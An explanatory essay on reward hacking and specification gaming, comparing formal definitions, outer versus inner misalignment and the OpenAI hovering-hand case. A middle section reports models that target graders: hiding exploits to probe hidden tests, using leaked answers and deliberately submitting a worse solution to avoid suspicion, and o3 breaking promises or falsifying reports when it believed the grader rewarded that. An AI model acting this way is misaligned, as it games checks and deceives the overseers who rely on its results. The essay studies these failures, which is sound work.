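A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its true reward is the number of rooms it cleans. If its score counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the score from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the score counts both the attic and the bedroom, no switch can raise the score while lowering the true reward. A higher score requires cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward, and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1.

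But this holds only if the robot always cleans the same rooms. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. Its average score is 0.9 and its average true reward is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, its score rises to 1 while its true reward falls to 1, so the score is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's average reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward for doing so. Whenever two reward functions' weights point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. For the cleaning robot, the weights are (1, 1, 0) for the score and (1,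 1, 1) for the true reward. The switch above changes how often the robot cleans each room by (0.1, 0, −1), which adds 0.1 to the score and subtracts 0.9 from the true reward.

Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't help, because these sets still leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction. But if the set of policies is finite, every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant.

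Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", so their definition of hackability is a poor way to sort good reward models from bad ones. They call it arguably too strict, and say that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. One reason is that the definition is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour with a low score and a high true reward. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and get a low score for it, but training is very unlikely to produce that behaviour.

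The definition doesn't mention what a policy represents or intends, or even whether anyone trains one. It describes a relation between two reward functions.

### Gaming as a lost correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that real reward functions could fail. They start from a base policy, which for a language model would be the one that exists before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward:

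J(π, r*) < J(π_base, r*)

The correlation requirement excludes cases where the score never tracked the goal. A policy trained on the true reward multiplied by −1 would behave terribly, but it would be odd to say it had gamed anything.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are clearly correlated under normal driving. But a policy trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, so that cars on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps never arrived. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 for the policy trained on speed, and −0.93 for a policy trained on the true reward. Training on a proxy also lowered the true reward in their other four environments, including one where a language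 model was trained on a small reward model and judged by a larger one, and the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

A high correlation between score and true reward gives little protection by itself. In a variant of the earlier example with rare strange answers, half of the ordinary answers have a true reward of 0.8 and half have 1.0, and the reward model scores them all correctly. One answer in 10,000 is strange, with a true reward of 0 and a score of 1.1. The correlation is about 0.99, but the policy that maximises the score again gives only the strange answer and does far worse than the base policy.

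*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. The two definitions disagree over a wide range of the earlier illustrative curve for best-of-n. Between about 1,400 and 200 billion answers per prompt, more optimization raises the reward model's score and lowers the gold reward. That is enough to make the pair hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but it isn't reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues', because the gold reward is still higher than the base policy's.

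Their threshold is practical because it marks the point where the designers would have done better not to train at all. But it can classify policies in strange ways. The policies that Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often but also succeeded more often, so by this standard they didn't hack anything if success is the true reward. Even the robot hand's hovering might not count as hacking, because if training began from a random policy that almost never grasped the ball, hovering may have been no worse than that policy.

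### What the directed sense adds

A policy games a scorer in the directed sense if it meets three conditions:

1. It represents the scorer, or at least what the scorer rewards.
2. It chooses its behaviour because of the score it expects.
3. If it came to believe that the scorer rewarded something else, it would change its behaviour to match, with no further training on rewards.

The last condition needs its final clause because any policy, even one that represents nothing about scoring, will eventually change if someone retrains it on a new reward.

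One existing definition close to this is "training-gaming", from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). A training-gaming AI system understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims at some part of that process, which could be the sensor data, the reward model's rating or the update to its own weights. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of good widgets. The engineer may like good reviews for their own sake, which Carlsmith calls the terminal case, or may want the raise that comes with them, which he calls the instrumental case. Both count as directed gaming.

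Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. They exclude older cases of specification gaming in which the policy had no awareness of its situation, citing OpenAI's 2017 post among others. They warn that the boundary isn't sharp, because awareness comes in degrees and a model may consider graders on coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

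### Exploitation without an exploiter

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a policy trained to get reward need not want reward. In the algorithms he discusses, such as PPO, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses after the policy acts to decide which actions to make more likely. The policy does not use this number when it acts.

An extremely small policy shows how far this can go. Suppose a robot hand has only two options, to hover in front of the ball or to lie idle, and its policy is a single number θ. It hovers with probability p = σ(θ). The reward model gives hovering a score of 1 and idling a score of 0. After each attempt, the simplest policy gradient algorithm changes θ by

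step size × reward × (slope of log p(action) with respect to θ)

For hovering, that slope is 1 − p. Idling earns no reward, so it leaves θ unchanged. With a step size of 1, θ therefore rises by p(1 − p) per attempt on average. If the chance of hovering starts at 10%, 27 updates of this average size raise it above 90%.

The trained policy exploits a mistake in the reward model very reliably, but it contains only one number, about 2.2, so it can't represent a camera, an evaluator or a score. The training algorithm that selected the policy didn't represent them either.

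Turner argues that selecting policies for earning a lot of reward need not produce policies that pursue reward. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet it did not produce organisms whose main goal is to pass on their genes. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a policy earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then the rewards favour "reach the goal", "reach red things" and "get reward" equally. Which of these the policy learns depends on what it already tends to compute. Turner expects a robot that earns reward for putting away rubbish to learn about rubbish first, because that is what its network is processing when the reward arrives.

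This argument has limits, some of which Turner states himself. He restricts it to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world. An algorithm that learns to predict reward and then searches for actions with high predicted reward uses reward as a target when it acts. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about his essay, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also writes that he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. That case matters most here, because such a model's training text probably includes a good deal about reward models. If the model sometimes considers what would score well, and its answer then earns a high reward, training can strengthen that habit. Turner adds that training on a broad range of tasks might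 favour it too, since thinking about reward can help with all of them, unlike knowledge specific to one task.

So the argument establishes that training can produce thin gaming without directed gaming. It doesn't establish that training never produces the directed kind.

### A hand that cannot know about the camera

Suppose the hand's policy was a small control network that received only the positions of the joints and the ball, and that it had learned by trial and error to place the hand between the camera and the ball.

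Moving the camera to the side of the table doesn't change the network's inputs, so its outputs stay the same. The hand keeps hovering where it was, 20 cm from the ball in the earlier example, and the evaluators can now see the gap. The hand stops doing this only after new, lower scores have changed the network's weights. We can therefore tell, without looking inside the network, that it fails the condition about a changed scorer. A policy that aimed at the evaluators' impression, and knew that the camera had moved, would have moved the hand to the new line of sight at once.

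The policy's weights do contain information about the camera, because where the hand hovers depends on where the camera stood during training. But if the camera moved, the hand would keep hovering in the old place until further training changed the weights.

A network that received the camera image would be harder to judge. It could learn to keep the hand in front of the ball in the picture, and it would adjust as soon as the camera moved, but it might be tracking only the overlap in its own input and not what the evaluators see. Testing this would require leaving that camera alone, giving the evaluators a different one, and telling the policy about the change. A small control network has no input for that information, whereas a language model can read it.

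### A model built to please reward models

Researchers deliberately created the clearest case of directed gaming of a learned reward. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to please reward models. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing what reward models prefer, and according to Højmark and colleagues' summary, the model generalized to behave accordingly. It also exploited biases that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

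Direct selection can't explain that last result, because no reward had ever strengthened these behaviours. The one-number policy, by contrast, hovers more often because hovering earned reward. The natural explanation, which fits all three conditions, is that the model had learned something like "do what reward models prefer" and combined it with what it had learned from the documents about those preferences.

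It is evidence that a language model can game a reward model in the directed sense. It gives little indication of how often ordinary RLHF produces this aim, because the researchers designed the training to produce it.

### Models that mention a scorer

More recent reports describe models that reason about a scorer without anyone having asked them to. Højmark and colleagues collected several:

- In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)
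- Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader probably checked and adapted their output to it.
- A snapshot of OpenAI's o3 found a file called grader.py in its working environment and inserted an unrelated piece of code because the file checked for it.

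None of these examples clearly shows a model targeting a reward model trained on human judgments. In the GPT-5.6 Sol and o3 examples, the scorer was a program. Mythos Preview had found an answer key, and the summary of the Opus 4.8 case doesn't specify what kind of grader the model had in mind. A program that runs tests may also be easier to target than a learned reward model, since a model with access to the file can read what it rewards.

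A model's reasoning text does not reliably show whether it is acting on a belief about its scorer. A model can act on such a belief without writing it down. On evaluations designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A model can also discuss the scorer at length and then ignore it when choosing what to do.

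A policy's output can even mislead readers about its motive. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognised the set-up as a test. One decided to follow the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward this. Someone who saw only its final choice would conclude that it cared about the users.

According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the model had distinct internal representations for training environments that were easier and harder to hack. When researchers altered the model's activations to suppress its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which suggests that it had been using that representation.

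### Changing what a model believes about its scorer

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the third condition directly by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and measuring whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

To do this, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated an invented fact as true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so the model couldn't just copy the behaviour. This also meant they didn't have to state the belief in the prompt, where the model might take it for a test.

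Their first attempts failed for an interesting reason. When a model learned that the grader liked a certain coding style and began to use it, it might have concluded that users liked the style too. The final method therefore sets the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

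(rate of A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B)

A positive difference means that the model favors the grader's preferences. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model.

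They then applied the method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and EU law.

One experiment tested honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needed a tool that required special rights, and to get those rights it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while another learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants tasks finished.

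| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early snapshot and about 68 for the late one. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

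The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise in most cases. It had apparently been acting all along as though the grader rewarded only finishing the task.

Two further results come from models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. After that training, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents concerned coding style and didn't mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned more than a narrow habit of editing tests.

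The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend, and the models didn't always recall the invented facts when they would have mattered. If the method finds nothing in a new model, it will be hard to know whether the model ignores its grader or just didn't learn the invented facts. These are the best available measurements of directed gaming that nobody deliberately trained into a model, but the invented grader was an automatic code grader, so they don't show that a policy trained on a learned model of human preferences does the same.

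### When aiming at the score is itself a learned goal

A policy may learn to aim at its score in the same way that Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. If a scorer is reliable, "do the task" and "do what the scorer rewards" lead to the same behaviour, so the reward can't favour one over the other. Højmark and colleagues introduce their subject with this comparison.

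If every score in training was correct, such a policy would fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, so directed gaming doesn't require an error in the reward model. The models from Redwood Research don't fit that definition, even if they ended up with a similar goal, because their training rewarded solutions that cheated.

"Gaming" can still be the right word for what the policy does. A policy can aim at its score even if we can explain how it came to do so, just as an employee who learned at school to work for marks may now really be working for performance reviews.

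Either kind of gaming can occur without the other. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, which moved its spoon behind the person's head, scored high and failed at the task, but there is no reason to think that it represented a scorer. The late o3 snapshot, by contrast, kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its designers would have wanted this, so it wasn't gaming in the thin sense, although much of its good behaviour seems to have depended on what it believed about the grader.

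The two kinds of policy also respond differently to a better reward model. Correcting the feeding robot's score for positions behind the head would stop training from favouring those positions. A policy that aims at the score would also behave better under the corrected reward, but it would still aim at the score. Højmark and colleagues point out that training can't penalise this aim while the policy correctly predicts what the scorer will reward, because it then earns the same reward as a policy that does what its developers intend.

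## Where the blame belongs

Published accounts of the hovering hand differ on where the fault lies. OpenAI wrote about policies that trick the evaluators, which makes the policy sound at fault. *AI Finds A Way* describes a failure in human perception. Krakovna and colleagues list the hand among behaviours they blame on "misspecification of the intended task, rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm."

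On this last view, a learning algorithm that finds a loophole has worked correctly. A researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can reach a stated objective might even welcome the loophole. It becomes a problem when someone wants the robot to grasp the ball. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment, so a badly placed camera counts as misspecification, as does a reward model that learned from inaccurate feedback or generalized poorly. By this definition, the hand's task was misspecified whichever of these caused the failure, so the term doesn't help anyone decide whether to move the camera or collect more labels.

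Researchers have proposed finer rules for assigning blame, usually in terms of outer and inner misalignment. Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* explains that, roughly, outer misalignment means the reward fails to capture what people want, while inner misalignment means a policy trained on the reward ends up acting on something else.

### Comparing objectives

One rule compares three objectives, which Shah and colleagues take from earlier work:

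- The ideal objective is what the designers wish for.
- The design objective is what they actually use to build the system.
- The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

Outer misalignment, or specification gaming, is a gap between the ideal and design objectives. Inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization, is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. This distinction works well for the agent that ran past the coin, because its design objective was a few lines of code that rewarded reaching the coin.

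Blame is harder to assign for the hand. Its ideal objective was to grasp the ball, and its revealed objective was something like "stay between the camera and the ball", but its design objective could be any of three things.

| Design objective | Does hovering satisfy it? | Kind of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| A high score from the reward model | Yes | Outer |
| The evaluators' approval | Only if hovering looks good to them | Outer if it does, inner if it doesn't |
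| The instruction to grasp the ball | No | Inner |

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who defined goal misgeneralization, later argued against sorting failures in this way, because people can know exactly what happened and still not know which objective the system was designed for. In his example, an AI system proposes changes to a company's code. During training, programmers correctly approve only the useful changes. Once in use, the system forces people to spend all day approving useless ones. It has departed from its design objective if that was to write changes a programmer would judge useful, but has achieved it if the objective was to get approval.

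Shah attributed the difficulty to not knowing what reward the designers would have given in a situation that never came up in training. A reader replied that designers can often find out by running the reward model on the new behaviour or asking the labellers. Shah agreed with the reader's more serious objection that it makes little sense to classify the system's failure by a reward that nobody gave, because that reward had no effect on the trained system.

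That exchange bears on the hand. The reward model's scores for hovering affected the policy, because the policy trained on them. The evaluators' opinion of hovering affected it only if someone labelled hovering clips. If nobody did, asking people now whether hovering looks like grasping would tell us something about the camera angle and what further labels would have done, but it wouldn't explain why the policy hovered.

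### Checking the feedback given in training

A second rule avoids hypothetical rewards by using only the feedback that the system received. The failure is outer misalignment if some of that feedback was bad, and inner misalignment if all of it was good but the system still behaved badly afterwards.

The policy's failure can be blamed on bad feedback, because the reward model gave it a high score for holding nothing. Whether the reward model's failure can also be blamed on bad feedback depends on the evaluators' labels, which OpenAI never published.

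It could be hard to judge whether the labels themselves are bad, because a policy could fail even if every label were defensible. An evaluator who sees the depth clearly may still reasonably prefer a hand held steady near the ball to one thrashing about. But many such choices would teach the reward model to score hovering far above thrashing, and a policy that rarely managed a grasp might learn to hover instead.

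Shah objects to this rule because people must first decide what good feedback means. It could mean rewarding all good outputs, or only those the system produced for good reasons. He showed how easily this confuses people by giving two versions of his story to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority called the plain version outer misalignment. Almost everyone called the other version inner misalignment, in which the system had noticed that it was in training and wrote useful code only to win people's trust. The longer version only adds detail to the plain one, so anyone who is sure that the longer version is inner misalignment shouldn't call the plain one outer. The word "trick" can have the same effect on readers of the story about the hand, because it suggests a detail about the policy for which there is no evidence.

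Another reader defended the rule for systems rewarded only for their outward behaviour. For these systems, a failure is outer if at some point in training the system was rewarded for doing something its programmers didn't want, as with every rewarded hover. Shah accepted that this test is well defined but doubted that it is useful, since most real cases mix good and bad feedback and it is unclear how many bad labels make a failure outer.

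The rule also needs a line between training and what comes after. For systems that keep learning, Shah suggested choosing a moment and treating everything before it as training data. If people labelled the hand's clips while it trained, the choice of moment could change the diagnosis. Just before the first hover, all the labels may have been correct, so the fault would be the reward model's misgeneralization in scoring that hover highly. A few hundred labels later, evaluators may have approved hovering many times, and the fault would then be bad labels. Both diagnoses could be right for the same run if the reward model's extrapolation started the behaviour and the evaluators then confirmed it.

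Shah and colleagues could not tell whether one of their examples was goal misgeneralization, because they lacked the labels. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from innocuous questions and carried this over to harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers had disagreed with one another.

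### Looking for the root cause

*Outer vs inner misalignment* starts with a test for cases where a trained policy does something competent but undesirable in a new environment. The misalignment is outer if the original reward function would score this behavior highly, and inner if not. The essay concedes that the test becomes unclear when the new environment is very different, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward.

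It therefore suggests a third rule, which classifies the misbehaviour by what mainly caused it. The cause could be incorrect rewards in training or the policy's inductive biases, meaning whatever makes a network learn one pattern and not another that fits the same data. A rough measure is how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few data points would have been enough, and clearly inner if almost no change would have helped.

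By this measure, the hand's policy is again an outer failure, because lower scores for hovering would very likely have stopped it. The measure is less clear for the reward model. If evaluators approved hovering, their labels could be corrected, but if nobody labelled it, someone would have to add new labels.

How easily anyone could correct the labels also depends on the display. With the original camera view, evaluators might have repeated the same mistake even if only a few labels needed correcting, but they could avoid it with white lines in the scene. The essay acknowledges that, as a result, more failures count as outer as people get better at assigning rewards. It describes this as an advantage, because failures that better rewards can fix are easier to deal with.

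Shah thinks this rule guides intuition better than the other two but is hard to make precise, because there is often no single root cause. He advises against sorting arbitrary failures into outer and inner, though he allows that a few cases, such as the coin agent, are clear. He recommends planning how to get good feedback and how to find new situations in which a system would behave badly.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes a milder remedy, which is to decide in advance what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for. Its example is a question-answering system that kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions. Designers could require the reward function to penalise kidnapping, or they could require training to produce a system that wouldn't do it even without a penalty. Either choice is workable, but someone has to make it. For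 the hand, the designers would have to decide whether evaluators are responsible for noticing depth, and whether the reward model is responsible for scoring behaviour that nobody has labelled. Data about the hand can't settle these questions, because they are about how to divide up the work.

### One event at two levels

Much of the disagreement about the hand arises because RLHF trains two networks. The labels are the specification for the reward model, which is in turn the specification for the policy.

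| | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | The reward model's scores | The evaluators' labels |
| Failure if those are wrong | Gaming, in the thin sense | Accurate copying of evaluator error |
| Failure if those are right but the network extends them badly | Goal misgeneralization | Reward-model misgeneralization |

A single event can involve both misgeneralization and gaming. When the feeding robot in Tien and colleagues' experiments moved its spoon behind the person's head, the reward model had misgeneralized from correct labels and the policy had gamed the reward model. Asking which of the two happened is therefore a mistake, because each term describes a different network.

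This also limits what Krakovna and colleagues can claim about learning algorithms. The algorithm that trained the feeding robot's policy worked as intended, but the reward it used was misspecified. That misspecification was itself a failure of learning, because another learning algorithm had produced the faulty reward model.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a different combination, in which people specify a goal imperfectly and the AI system also generalizes badly once in use. Both are failures of the policy, one after the other. The hand could have failed in both ways if its policy had no camera input and someone had moved the camera after training. Its training reward was wrong, and even the people whose approval that reward was meant to predict would no longer approve of its hovering. Under the score-based test, the new failure would count as inner misalignment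 if the reward reflects what those people now see. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization would exclude it, because the training feedback was incorrect.

#### A reward model pursues nothing

From the table, reward-model misgeneralization might seem to be just goal misgeneralization in another network. Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any system that could do the intended task but whose behaviour fits some other goal, whether or not the system represents a goal internally. Read literally, it might cover a reward model that very accurately scored whether the hand overlaps the ball in the picture.

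A reward model receives a clip and returns a number. It can't choose the next clip, get round an obstacle or make overlap more common. The coin agent could do things like these, which is why it failed competently. Shah and colleagues worry about goal misgeneralization because coherent pursuit of the wrong goal can do more harm than random behaviour. A wrong score has no effect until someone uses it, and in RLHF, policy training searches for behaviour that gets the score.

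The two also differ in what causes the unfamiliar situation. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping better always earned more reward. Once it became good enough to clear the forest, it kept chopping through a long period of almost no reward. The agent's skill had created the conditions in which it failed. In RLHF, the policy creates the conditions in which the reward model fails, so both networks need repair. Wolf and colleagues' continued policies stayed bad even after their reward models had received new labels.

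The requirement that the system be capable of the intended task is still useful in the hand example. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little further training would let it do the task well. A reward model that received three-dimensional positions would probably meet this requirement. One that received only the camera image might never learn to tell hovering from grasping, in which case it would fail because it lacked information.

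### Changing one part at a time

One way to look for causes is to change one part of the system, leave the rest alone and see whether the failure goes away. No one has published such a test for the hand, so all the numbers here are invented.

Before training, the hand flails 90% of the time, hovers 9% and grasps the ball 1%. The reward model scores these behaviours 0, 0.9 and 1, but only grasping has any true value. The KL coefficient β is 0.2. By the formula for the optimal policy, training therefore multiplies the odds of hovering rather than flailing by e^(0.9/0.2), about 90, and the odds of grasping rather than flailing by e^(1/0.2), about 148.

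| Set-up | Flail | Hover | Grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After training | 9% | 77% | 14% |
| After training, if hovering scores 0 | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| After training, with β = 1 | 78% | 19% | 2% |
| After training, with β = 0.02 | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| After training, if the hand starts with 1% hovering and 9% grasping | 6% | 6% | 88% |

The trained hand mostly hovers, although the reward model scores grasping highest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines misspecification as a proxy's failure to preserve the true reward's ordering, and by that definition this reward model is barely misspecified. It correctly ranks grasping first, and its only error in ordering is to rank one worthless behaviour above another. The hand learns to hover because the gap between those two scores is large and the hand rarely grasps at the start of training.

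Correcting the score prevents the failure, and so does optimizing much harder or starting from a hand that grasps more often than it hovers. If a cause is anything without which the failure wouldn't have happened, then the score, the penalty and the starting policy are all causes. This example illustrates Shah's point about root causes with numbers. *AI Finds A Way* makes a similar observation about a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon forever, hitting the same targets for points. The agent probably wouldn't have done so if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon.

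Still, people blame the score rather than the lagoon because the score is wrong. A score of 0.9 for an empty hand is inaccurate about what the hand has achieved, whereas a penalty of 0.2 or a clumsy starting policy isn't inaccurate about anything. That is a good reason to call the score the fault, but it relies on a standard of correctness as well as on cause and effect.

The row with β = 0.02 also qualifies a warning from Krakovna and colleagues that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would miss. Here the worst optimizer flails, the middle one hovers and the best one grasps. The warning would hold if hovering scored 1.1 instead of 0.9, because optimizing harder would then lead to almost nothing but hovering.

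Whether a reward is good enough can therefore depend on the policy. The same faulty scores produce 14% grasps from one starting policy and 88% from another. A comment on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* includes this dependence in its definition of outer alignment. Under that definition, a reward process is adequate if the actual system would produce good outcomes by maximising it as well as that system can.

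#### The test that separates the diagnoses

The evaluators may have been fooled by hovering and would have given it 0.9 themselves, or they would have given it 0 and the reward model extrapolated badly. Every row of the table would be the same in either case, so we can't find out which is true by retraining the hand with another penalty.

Relabelling the hovering clips can show whether evaluators value hovering itself. Evaluators would compare pairs of clips in the original camera view, one of hovering and one of flailing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they will pick hovering 71% of the time if they value it 0.9 above flailing, and 50% of the time if they value the two equally. A hundred comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish these cases, since chance typically shifts the count by about five.

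The next step is to repeat the test with the white lines in the scene. If people prefer hovering only in the original view, the display misled them. If they prefer it in both views, they may be giving credit for getting close, which their instructions should address. If they prefer it in neither view, the error came from the reward model.

The people who labelled the hand in 2017 presumably know the answer, so the test would need new evaluators with the same instructions. Even then, if nobody labelled hovering during training, the new evaluators' mistakes would show that the view was misleading, but not that mistaken labels produced the score.

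Some work on real robots now includes such checks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models overrated unsafe or superficially correct behaviour. Those errors belong to the reward models, because human evaluators looked at the behaviour and rejected it. Liang, Lin and colleagues also assembled 1,117 videos of robots at work and separately labelled what had happened and whether a given camera view was enough to judge it. Some tests show the same attempt with and without the decisive view. None of the 27 automatic evaluators they tried signalled that the decisive view was missing. Replacing the hand's human evaluators with one of these models would probably not have exposed the camera problem.

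### The verdict on the hand

The evidence favours the view that the display misled the evaluators. OpenAI's account comes from people who ran the experiment, and its context supports the usual reading. The sentence about tricking evaluators follows a warning that the method works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct, and the word "relatedly" links them.

The choice of repair supports the same conclusion. If a team thought the reward model had merely extrapolated badly, the obvious fix would be to collect more labels, and the team would have no particular reason to redraw the scene.

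This makes the diagnosis probable but doesn't prove it. The team could have been mistaken about its own system, and nobody else can check without the labels. Later retellings add no evidence. *AI Finds A Way* gathered many first-hand accounts from researchers, but its only listed source for the hand is OpenAI's post.

There is little doubt that the hand scored well without grasping anything, or that the original view made depth hard to judge. Mistaken labels likely produced the high score, but it is unknown whether the reward model's own errors contributed. There is no evidence that the policy aimed to deceive anyone.

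### Cause, repair and responsibility

The part that caused a failure may not be the easiest part to change. *AI Finds A Way* distinguishes agents that exploit their reward from agents that exploit their environment. The usual repair is to revise the reward in the first case and the environment in the second. The paper classes the hand as a case of an exploited reward, yet OpenAI fixed it by changing the scene. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, the reward model couldn't distinguish one drawer from another, and the researchers changed the pictures it received instead of the model.

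A comment on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* generalizes the point with the example of AI control, a field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems even if they have the wrong aims. Such work can reduce the danger from inner misalignment without correcting the misalignment itself. So a successful fix is weak evidence about what caused the problem, and researchers who know the cause still have to choose how to address it.

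For the hand, better depth cues were probably well worth the effort. OpenAI's backflip needed about 900 judgments, which took a person less than an hour. If grasping needed a similar number, collecting a fresh set after drawing the lines would have taken little time. The team could also have written a formula that checked whether the ball had left the platform. They had spent two hours writing one for the backflip and thought the resulting flip was less elegant than the one trained from human feedback. But the purpose of the experiment was to do without such a formula.

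A reward model or a robot hand's control policy can cause a failure, but only people can be responsible for it, because a model or policy has no duty of care and can't answer for what it did. *AI Finds A Way* says that some game-playing agents did not know their behaviour was undesirable and were only maximising the feedback they got, and as far as anyone knows, the same was true of the hand.

The evaluators would deserve some blame if they had been careless. If they judged honestly from pictures that hid the depth, whoever chose the pictures is responsible. OpenAI's remark that the method is only as good as its evaluators is correct about causes, but it would be an unfair way to assign blame. If team members did the labelling themselves, they filled both roles.

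How much blame the designers deserve depends on what they could have foreseen, what was at stake and what they did next. In 2017 the hand was simulated and could hurt no one, and OpenAI's team noticed the problem, fixed it and published it. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the assumptions behind a bad specification are often details that never occurred to the designer. That is a fair excuse the first time, but a poor one for someone who, after nine years of warning, makes the same error by training a real robot on judgments from a single camera without checking whether that camera can show that the robot has grasped an object.
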